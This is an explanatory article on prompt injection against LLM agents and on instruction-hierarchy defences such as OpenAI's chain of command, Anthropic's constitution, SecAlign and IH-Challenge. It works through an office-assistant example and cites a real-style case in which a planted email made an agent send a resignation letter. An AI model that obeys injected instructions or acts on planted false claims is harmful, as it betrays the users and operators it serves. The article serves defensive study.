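# Prompt injection and instruction-hierarchy vulnerabilities in LLM agents

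## How an LLM agent receives instructions and makes decisions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a continuation. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop, in which it reads text, calls tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment service, and acts on the results. People use agents to answer email, write software and book travel, and much of that work involves reading what strangers wrote. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in the model's input to make it act against the instructions of the people it works for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) calls prompt injection the most critical vulnerability in deployed agents.

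An agent normally has two principals, meaning parties whose instructions it should follow. The operator is the company or developer that deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions, usually in a text called the system prompt. The user gives the agent a task within the operator's limits. By default, anyone else whose words reach the agent, through a web page, an email or a file, has no right to direct it.

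Suppose a company has deployed an LLM agent as an office assistant, with access to staff mailboxes and a payment account. Three suppliers have emailed offers, and the office manager asks the agent to compare them and pay a deposit to the best one.

### The agent loop

The model only turns text into more text. Separate software, called the harness, assembles what the model reads, runs the tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The same loop applies to the office assistant as follows.

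1. The harness gathers the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the manager's request.
2. It submits them as a single prompt, which the software serving the model converts into tokens, the integers that stand for words and pieces of words in the model's vocabulary.
3. The model continues the sequence. Its output is either a finished reply or a request for a tool call, here a request to open the first supplier's email.
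4. The harness runs the call and appends the result. The supplier's email now stands in the same sequence as the manager's request.
5. The harness sends the longer sequence back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user.

Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the old one. The first supplier's email is therefore still in the prompt, word for word, when the model compares the other two offers and when it proposes a payment. The harness compresses the sequence only when it approaches the maximum length. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary of the conversation and the harness continued from that summary. Such a summary can mix the user's requests with tool results, restating both in the model's own words.

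The sequence is divided into messages. In the format OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models, reserved tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a header gives its role. The five roles are system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message. The documentation prints a complete exchange about the weather in San Francisco as one unbroken string containing the standing instructions, the question, the model's reasoning, its call to a weather service, and the temperature that came back. The roles are also ranked, with system highest and tool lowest, for cases where instructions conflict. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the tool label should mark text as outside content, which the model can use but should never obey.

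A role label records the channel through which text arrived, but not its provenance, meaning where it originally came from. For example, Codex's harness puts a description of the working directory and instructions gathered from several sources under the user role, although the user typed none of this into the conversation. The office assistant has the opposite problem. Every email it opens arrives as tool output, whether it is a message from a supplier or colleague, or the manager's note from last week on how to choose suppliers.

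Ordinary programs usually take different inputs through separate interfaces. An LLM agent holds them all in one memory, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, points out. Its threat model treats the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted and tool output as untrusted, yet all three help to determine the agent's next action.

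### What delegation asks of an agent

The manager's request does not specify which emails to read, the amount of the deposit, or whether "best" means the cheapest offer, the fastest delivery or the safest product. The assistant has to work these out from what it finds in the inbox.

People delegate tasks so that they don't have to work out such details themselves. A manager who specified the payee and the amount would already have done most of the work. In *ARGUS* (2026), Wang and colleagues call these jobs context-dependent tasks, because the agent must decide what to do based on what it observes along the way. They criticize existing benchmarks for mostly using tasks that the prompt specifies in full, and introduce a benchmark called AgentLure to correct this. It has ten tasks for each of four settings (banking, travel, workspace and Slack), and the user prompts deliberately leave details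 unresolved so that the agent has to read the context before choosing an operation.

To carry out a delegated task, an agent therefore has to know who is allowed to instruct it and decide on steps that nobody specified. An attacker can target either ability.

Suppose the first supplier writes into its offer a line telling any AI assistant to forward the competing bids to the supplier's address. The supplier has no authority over the assistant, and nothing in the manager's request involves sending anyone's bid anywhere. If the assistant forwards the bids, it has committed an *instruction-hierarchy failure*: it followed an instruction from a source that had no authority to give it. (Ranking two sources wrongly, such as a user above the operator on a matter the operator has settled, is the same kind of failure.)

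Now suppose the supplier's offer contains no instructions, only a false safety certificate. The assistant reads it, concludes that this offer is the safest of the three, and pays the deposit. It has followed only the manager's instructions. This is a *judgement failure*, in which the agent ranks its instructions correctly but someone has misled it about the facts, the means or the risks it considers when deciding how to carry them out.

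Perfect knowledge of where each piece of text came from would stop the first attack but do little against the second. The assistant already knows that the certificate came from the supplier, which is where certificates normally come from. It also cannot protect itself by ignoring whatever suppliers write, because it has to compare their offers.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same point with an emailed request for a travel refund that says the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the department head really did. A defence that cuts the agent off from all outside content will refuse the refund whether or not the claim is true. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a human customer-service worker who is allowed to grant refunds. The worker knows that customers are not the employer, but can still believe a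 customer's false claim that an earlier refund never arrived.

Some messages test both how an agent ranks its sources and how it judges facts. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test emails, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement and adds that company policy already authorises the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. This statement is both a factual claim and a claim to permission. An agent that treats the email itself as granting permission has ranked its sources wrongly. An agent that knows that only its principals can grant permission, but wrongly concludes from the email that they have done so, has misjudged a fact. Both agents would send the same acknowledgement, so an observer who saw only the sent mail could not tell which failure had occurred.

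### Prompt injection and its relatives

Preamble, a security company, privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*. The attack drew public attention that September, when Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples using OpenAI's GPT-3. He asked the model to translate into French a passage that contained an order to ignore the translation task and print a taunt. The model printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning about such tricks to the prompt. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", which is still used.

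Goodside's attack was a *direct* injection, in which the attacker writes straight into the model's input, as a customer might when typing to a shop's chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker without this access can put text in a web page or email, which an application then fetches for an unsuspecting user. The paper named this *indirect* prompt injection and demonstrated it on systems of that period, including Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4. Indirect injection is the main concern for agents, since every tool that returns outside text is a possible route. Both attacks on the office assistant are indirect and arrive through the inbox.

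Greshake and colleagues also described a case that falls between direct and indirect injection. A user copies a snippet containing hidden text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chat. The whole message is then labeled as the user's, although the attacker wrote part of it.

*Jailbreaking* differs from prompt injection, though the techniques overlap. A jailbreaker is usually the user, trying to bypass the restrictions that the developer placed on the model's behaviour. An early method was to describe an imaginary scenario in which the model had no restrictions. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the action the attacker wants may be harmless in itself. For example, office assistants routinely forward emails, but forwarding one becomes harmful when an attacker requests it. Ye and colleagues classify a user message that imitates a more privileged source, such as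 a system prompt, as both a jailbreak and an injection. They otherwise treat jailbreaking as the broader category.

Sources use "prompt injection" differently. Greshake and colleagues wrote of planted prompts, which suggests commands. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a type of social engineering and requires a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection by a user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the term to false claims that contain no command. Under their definition, the false safety certificate and the order to forward the bids are both prompt injections, since each is planted text that makes the assistant act against what the manager asked for. This wider usage is reasonable, but a defence that "stops prompt injection" may then stop only one of the two attacks. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026),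 separates the threats, tracing indirect injection and jailbreaking to a single mechanism, the failure to distinguish directives from content, and poor decisions and social engineering to other mechanisms.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Many websites look up a visitor's record by sending the database a command in a language called SQL. If a careless programmer builds that command by pasting the visitor's username into a prewritten string, a visitor can enter a "username" that closes the quotation early and adds a second command, such as one that deletes the whole table. The database then runs both commands.

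The reliable remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value and never as a command. Willison hoped prompts could likewise keep instructions in one parameter and data in another. He soon learned that one GPT-3 variant already had separate fields for instructions and input, and that attacks through the input field still worked. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had no idea how to beat it reliably. By April 2023 he considered parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the architecture of current models.

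In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. A database engine, by contrast, executes instructions and stores or looks up data, and parameterised queries enforce that existing separation. Training a model to favour some text over other text, or marking certain passages as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

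Text from a tool is marked with role labels, which are themselves tokens in the sequence. The model has learned to give these labels weight, but no separate component blocks a command that appears under the wrong label.

David C worries that engineers who know SQL injection may assume prompt injection has an equivalent patch and design their systems accordingly. He prefers to compare it to the older problem of the confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He therefore advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, and says an LLM may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI expressed a similar view that month, writing that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be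 fully solved (reported in Fortune, 2025).

The argument gives good reason to think that no model of the present design will offer the same guarantee as a parameterised query. It does not establish whether one attack in two or one in ten thousand will succeed against a particular agent. That difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to deploy an office assistant.

The comparison also fails in a second way, which is not part of the NCSC's argument. Suppose a perfect parameterised prompt existed, so that no text from a supplier could ever act as a command. It would block the order to forward the rival bids, but the false certificate would still get through, because the supplier offered it as data and the assistant would use it as data. A parameterised query likewise stores a forged certificate number as faithfully as a genuine one. OpenAI's 2026 article on agent design describes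 the same difficulty with filters, which must detect a lie to catch a well-made deceptive message, often without the context that would expose it.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Whether a defence works is then a matter of rates, and researchers report two in particular. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached:

attack success rate = attacked cases in which the attacker succeeds ÷ all attacked cases

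The figure needs a concrete definition of success. Ye and colleagues gave agents access to a command line and a local file of secrets, asked them to summarise a web page containing a hidden injection, and counted a success when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. For the office assistant, the first attack succeeds if the assistant sends the rival bids to the supplier. The second attack is harder to score because the supplier with the false certificate might have won anyway. The tester therefore has to build a case in which an honest comparison would favour another supplier.

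A success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker who makes *k* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 2% per attempt, fifty attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the actual chance may be higher if the attacker learns from failures, and will be lower if the attacker repeats one text that the model reliably ignores.

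The second measure is *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Researchers measure it with and without an attack, since an agent may resist an injection and still abandon its task. Utility has to be reported alongside the attack success rate because an assistant that refuses to open any email will never forward a bid or believe a false certificate, but it will never choose a supplier either. The choice of test tasks can hide this loss of utility. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress what the agent reads from its surroundings, which does little harm when the user's prompt already contains everything the task requires. The manager's request doesn't contain everything, so such a defence could prevent the office assistant from choosing a supplier.

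## The instruction hierarchy: its rules and how models are trained to follow it

An agent that reads everything in one sequence needs a way to decide whose instructions to follow. An *instruction hierarchy* ranks sources to determine which instruction prevails when two conflict. A model developer writes down the ranking and trains its models to follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their hierarchies, which differ in how much they leave to the model's discretion.

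### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command and publishes it in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. In that version, OpenAI sets the limits, developers (OpenAI's word for operators) direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model's work within the bounds set by both, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an older one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

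The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sets out five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

- *Root* rules appear only in the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- *System* rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
- *Developer* instructions come from the operator.
- *User* instructions come from the person using the product.
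- *Guidelines* are defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

Everything else has no authority, including tool output, images, attachments, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text inside a user's message. The top two levels were equal until OpenAI separated them in September 2025 to make clear which rules no conversation can change, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

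To apply the ranking, the model collects the instructions in the Model Spec and in unquoted text from OpenAI, the operator and the user. It drops any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, that a later message of equal rank has replaced, or that look like mistakes, and follows the rest. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator has set up a maths tutor that may give only hints, and a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints. The model should also consider the intent behind instructions as well as their wording. If a user of a recipe app asks for the latest sports news, the model should steer the conversation back to cooking, even if the operator has never mentioned sport.

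OpenAI gives its models a fairly small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that users and operators can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects training models to judge for themselves which instructions serve society, because that would leave the company deciding moral questions for everyone.

In the 2026 revision, OpenAI now treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the whole document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives one of the new examples, which could apply to the office assistant. A user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop in a case involving the supplier's bank details. The ranking alone would not require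 it to stop, because the user's permission covers the payment.

### Anthropic's principal hierarchy

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. Claude generally trusts them in that order, but Anthropic states that this is not a strict hierarchy. An operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses some trust, and users have protections that no operator can remove.

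Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator much as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer. If an airline uses Claude as a customer-service agent and forbids it to discuss the weather, Claude should comply even without an explanation, because the airline plausibly doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

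OpenAI can protect users in the same way, but only by placing the protection at the root or system level, because developer instructions override anything lower. This strict ordering makes conflicts easier to predict, since anyone who knows the levels of two instructions knows which one should win. It also makes training easier to grade, because a test case has a fixed right answer. Anthropic's approach copes better with a bad operator whose misconduct no rule covers, but two careful readers of the constitution may disagree about what Claude should do. The approaches differ in degree, as OpenAI's model also has to interpret intent and Anthropic also has some fixed rules.

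Both companies tell their models to treat instructions in tool output as information. Anthropic gives the example of a user who shares an email containing instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to help the user. Under either company's rules, the office assistant should not forward the competing bids when the first supplier's offer tells it to, but it could warn the manager about the supplier's attempt.

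### When the user says "do what the document says"

Suppose the manager writes, "Follow the purchasing guide on the intranet." The guide reaches the assistant as tool output, so it has no authority of its own, but the manager wants the assistant to follow it.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a principal can delegate authority to a document explicitly, in unquoted text, and sometimes implicitly. For example, a programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the instructions in the project's README file and in its AGENTS file, where developers leave directions for coding agents. OpenAI added this implicit delegation to the Model Spec in October 2025. The model should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the model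 should ask. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and state its assumption in the answer.

A source also deserves more trust when the user has more control over it. In OpenAI's comparison, a model should trust an AGENTS file in the project's own directory more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and should not trust a random web page at all.

A principal can delegate all or part of its authority, but no more than it has. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's system prompt forbids free shipping. The operator passes on a customer's saved preferences and tells the model to use them only for style. The preferences ask for a courteous closing phrase and for any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should add the phrase and refuse the discount.

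Attackers can also exploit delegation. In another example, a user tells the model to apply the security procedures on a company wiki, but someone has altered the page to call for disabling two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. Because the user gave the page authority, the ranking alone does not determine whether the model should follow these instructions. They are recognizable as an attack because no IT department would normally ask for such changes, and the model should check with the user before acting.

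The instruction to limit harmful side effects was a root rule in October 2025 but is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. In theory, a user can now tell the agent to follow a web page's instructions without considering the consequences, although thezvi reports an assessment that the change has no practical effect, given what users could already authorise.

Under Anthropic's rule, the manager's sentence about the purchasing guide is the instruction and the guide supplies the details. The constitution also says that if another AI agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and should check consequential approvals against other available information. The same applies to the claim, in the supplier-agreement email described earlier, that company policy already authorised the assistant to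 reply.

### Hierarchies with many tiers

Message roles provide only a few ranks, and an agent often needs more to order its sources. The office assistant might read the finance department's payment rules, the manager's request, the manager's note from last week, a colleague's suggestion, a report from another agent and a supplier's offer. All but the manager's request may arrive as tool output, though they should not carry equal weight. A many-tier hierarchy gives each source its own rank.

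Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state a rule for OpenAI's four main message roles that extends to any number of tiers. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the source at rank *i*, counting down from the top. At each rank the set of permitted responses changes as follows:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets

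*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each source narrows the set of permitted responses if it doesn't contradict the sources above it, and otherwise has no effect. Suppose the finance department caps deposits at £1,000, the manager wants a deposit paid today, and last week's note specifies payment by card. These instructions are compatible, so the permitted responses are card payments of up to £1,000, made today. A supplier's demand for £3,000 by bank transfer has no effect, because it contradicts the instructions above it.

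Suppose the supplier asks the assistant to forward the competing bids. If no higher source has mentioned sharing bids, the request conflicts with none of their instructions, and the formula, taken literally, would have the assistant comply. Giving the supplier the lowest rank therefore still lets its instructions take effect when no higher source conflicts with them. OpenAI's separate "no authority" category excludes the supplier's instruction before any comparison, and a many-tier hierarchy needs something similar. The hierarchy must also specify what each source may decide. The finance department, for example, can rule on payments but probably not on which supplier has the safest product.

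Agents that direct other agents add further tiers to the hierarchy. Under OpenAI's rules, any agent that the model delegates work to must stay within the limits the user agreed to. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to act as an operator or user towards the agents it directs, and to treat what they send back as information rather than instructions. A malicious instruction that a subordinate agent copies from a web page therefore gains no authority when it reaches Claude.

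### From written rules to behaviour

Models don't always follow the ranking their developer publishes. When OpenAI tested its models on examples drawn from across the Model Spec, GPT-4o, released in 2024, complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures cover much more than the chain of command, but OpenAI reports improvement on that part too. According to OpenAI, models fall short because training can lag behind revisions to the Spec, it can never cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere.

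*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites IHEval, a benchmark with four ranked sources. Performance on it fell sharply when the sources conflicted, and stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little. Developers have mostly turned to fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on chosen examples.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in April 2024 and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it. They divided lower-ranked instructions into *aligned* ones, which fit the higher-ranked instructions, and *misaligned* ones, which conflict with them. If a system prompt sets up a car-sales assistant, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned, and an order to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned. A model that ignored both kinds would be safe but useless, so they had to train the model to distinguish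 between them.

For aligned instructions, the researchers split a compound request, such as "write a twenty-line poem in Spanish", into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to answer the original request in full. For misaligned instructions, they added a conflicting lower-ranked instruction and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen it. They treated every instruction in tool output as misaligned, which avoided the problem with compatible requests such as the supplier's but did not allow for delegation.

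Training improved the model's resistance to every kind of attack tested. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks, a side effect that later methods have also had to deal with.

### Separating instructions from data

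In 2024 Chen, Piet and colleagues at Berkeley proposed StruQ, short for *structured queries*, the closest practical version of the parameterised prompt that Willison had wished for. The application supplies its instruction and the outside data separately, and a front end joins them using reserved tokens that mark where each part starts. The front end also deletes anything in the data that resembles those tokens, so an attacker can't fake the end of the data and the start of a new instruction.

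The front end guarantees that the boundary markers are genuine, but a model must be trained to respect them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two small open models from 2023, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, on ordinary instruction-following examples, some of which had a second instruction hidden in the data. The correct output was always the answer to the real instruction.

Later that year, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced SecAlign, which keeps StruQ's format but changes the training. StruQ shows the model only the right response, while SecAlign also shows it the wrong response and trains it to prefer the right one.

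A training example for the office assistant would consist of an input and two responses. The input, *x*, contains the manager's request to compare the offers, followed in the data section by the three emails, one of which tells AI assistants to forward the competing bids. The preferred response, *y*⁺, compares the offers. The rejected response, *y*⁻, forwards the bids. SecAlign minimises the following loss, which comes from a general technique called direct preference optimisation:

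loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives response *y* to input *x*, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The expression in square brackets measures how much more the preferred response has gained than the rejected one since training began.

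At the start both ratios equal 1, so the bracket equals zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of comparing the offers and divides the probability of forwarding the bids by eight. The bracket becomes log 16, about 2.77, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.56. Either change alone would also lower the loss. StruQ's training, by contrast, raises the probability of the right response and reduces that of the wrong one only indirectly.

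To make such pairs, the researchers took two ordinary instruction-following examples and inserted the instruction from one into the data of the other. They used the normal answer to the inserted instruction as the rejected response, so nobody had to write or label attacks.

Meta SecAlign, released in July 2025, applied the method to two larger models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues gave untrusted data its own message role, alongside system and user. They varied whether the inserted instruction came at the start or end of the data, so that the model could not simply learn to ignore one position. They also had the original model write the responses, so that the training would not change its style. Meta published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so other researchers can inspect and attack it.

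All these examples train the model to resist an instruction. The false safety certificate contains no instruction, so the recipe produces no rejected response for it, and a model could reach the lowest possible loss while still treating the certificate as true.

### Marking every token

Role markers appear only at the start and end of a message, so a model processing the middle of a long email has to infer the text's source from distant tokens. In 2024, Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed *instructional segment embedding*, which labels every token with its source.

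A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers on which all its later calculations operate. The method learns one more list for each source, such as system, user or data, and adds it to the embedding of every token from that source:

input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its source

The word "forward" thus enters the model as slightly different numbers when the manager writes it than when a supplier does. The harness assigns the source, so nothing the supplier writes can change it. The model still has to learn from training examples how the added numbers should affect its behaviour. As with role labels, text that the manager pastes into the chat counts as the user's, whoever wrote it.

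Zeng and colleagues try to restore the ranking without training. Their method, V-Steer, changes the numbers that a model stores for each token after reading the prompt. It estimates which internal components give a lower-ranked instruction more influence than a conflicting higher-ranked one, then strengthens the stored numbers for the higher-ranked instruction and weakens those for the lower-ranked one. On one set of simple conflicts, V-Steer raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, obeyed the system instruction from 4.9% to 92.0%. Using the method requires knowing where the two conflicting passages are, which may be hard when an attack is one sentence somewhere in an inbox.

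### IH-Challenge

IH-Challenge, a dataset that Guo and colleagues at OpenAI released in March 2026, is the most fully documented recent effort to train models to follow the hierarchy. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works badly when the scoring is unreliable. A model can pass a test with conflicting instructions by refusing everything, or fail it because the task was too hard, a second model judging the response made a mistake, or the "right" answer was debatable.

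The researchers designed the tasks around these problems. Each task contains a high-ranking message, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that grades the response. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict. For example, a system message might tell the model never to reveal a PIN, and the program can check whether the PIN appears in the reply. The program checks only whether the response follows the high-ranking message, so the grade stays valid whatever an attacker puts in the slot.

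The tasks fall into four families. The first imposes a single rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or avoiding emoji, and the second combines two to six rules. In the third, the model has to find something in a message and report it in an exact format, for example the latest city name from a list of seven. In the fourth, an attacker rewrites a harmless request to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. For example, the model fails if it won't share a password that the system message says isn't confidential.

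A language model wrote the tasks, their grading programs, and sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers discarded programs that did not separate the passing responses from the failing ones, then reviewed the remaining tasks by hand.

During training, a second model fills the slot. This attacker has no safety training and does not change. It writes a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training (the defender), checks whether the attack worked, and revises the message until it succeeds, gives up or runs out of tries. The defender then answers the final message several times, the program grades the answers, and training adjusts the defender based on the grades. Attacks get harder during training because the attacker has to beat an improving defender. The researchers mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the defender's other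 abilities.

Training GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy produced GPT-5-Mini-R and raised the average score across 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table gives selected results, with 1.00 as the best possible score.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
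| TensorTrust attacks, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (prompt injection) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Not refusing harmless requests, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Not refusing harmless requests, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
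| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The jump from 0.44 to 1.00 matters most for agents. That test consists of attacks meant to make an agent send malicious emails or do similar damage, while the training tasks are mostly about the wording of a reply, so the model seems to have learned something more general than keeping PINs secret. But the test is a fixed collection of attacks, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the model would resist attacks designed for it. The model gained only three points on CyberSecEval 2, a public test, and did not improve at handling conflicts between system and developer messages.

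The new model was no more likely to refuse harmless requests, because its training included the fourth family of tasks. When the researchers left that family out, the average score for resisting attacks rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Someone comparing only the attack scores would therefore have chosen the worse model. Even when trained on the full mixture of tasks, the new model did somewhat worse in ordinary chat and on the measure of user preference.

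The training also made the model follow safety rules more closely when they appeared in the system prompt. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of helpfulness. The researchers suggest that a dangerous request from a user is another lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one.

They then paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went, usually offering a bounty of $510 per challenge for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, although they averaged about 33 attempts per task against the former and 52 against the latter. When a second copy of the model checked each answer for violations, the success rate fell to 7.1%. The attacks were on IH-Challenge's own tasks, so the result doesn't show how well an agent with access to a mailbox would have resisted them.

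### Training against automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a related method for agents. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages and email and act on them for the user.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find injections that work on the Atlas agent. This attacker model drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI expects that access to the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers don't normally have, will help it find weaknesses before they do.

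One attack the system found used an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

When the attacker finds a new class of successful injection, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it and uses the records to improve the safeguards around the model. It had already released one such agent to all Atlas users. Unlike in IH-Challenge, the attacker targets a whole agent working over many steps, where a harmful outcome may be much harder to grade than a leaked PIN.

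Guo and colleagues also froze the defender, GPT-5-Mini-R, and trained an attacking model against it, rewarding the attacker each time it caused a violation. The attacker's success rate started low, because the defender's resistance carried over to attackers it had not trained against, but rose as the attacker learned what worked on this model. An output monitor slowed the rise considerably. Guo and colleagues propose training attacker and defender together, each against the latest version of the other. They suspect this may require tasks a program can grade, because with a less exact score the two models could drift towards winning the game without making the defender more secure.

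## Why models obey text that has no authority

Training in the hierarchy makes models harder to hijack, but they still sometimes follow instructions from sources that had no right to give them.

Suppose the office assistant forwards the competing bids because the first supplier asked it to in an email. The model may have mistaken the supplier's sentence for the manager's. It may have recognized the sentence as outside text but followed it anyway because it ranked its sources incorrectly. Or the harness may have attached the wrong label, so that the model ranked its sources correctly based on false information. The manager would see the same forwarded email in every case, but each fault needs a different fix.

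Models sometimes obey text that has no authority because it is wrongly labeled. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., August 2026) describes how a harness can pass on outside text without marking its source, so the model receives it as a user request. Training the model to respect labels can't correct this, and any other check that relies on the label will repeat the error.

### Mistaking who is speaking

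Ye and colleagues attribute prompt injection to what they call *role confusion*. They argue that a model infers who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds, and only a little from the label the harness gives it. The model can therefore treat a command on a web page as the user's if it sounds like something a user would write.

Testing this required measuring which role a model assigns to a piece of text before it writes any reply. At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes one hidden state and predicts a property of the token, in this case its role.

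Ordinary conversations are poor training data for such a probe because style varies with the label. User messages, for example, sound like users, so the probe might learn the style instead of the label. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, labeled as system text, user text, tool output, the assistant's reply and the model's own reasoning (the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers). Since the copies differed only in their labels, the probe could only learn how the label affects the hidden state.

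For a token with hidden state *h*, this kind of probe computes

P(role *r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ·*h* + *b*ᵣ) ÷ Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ·*h* + *b*ₛ)

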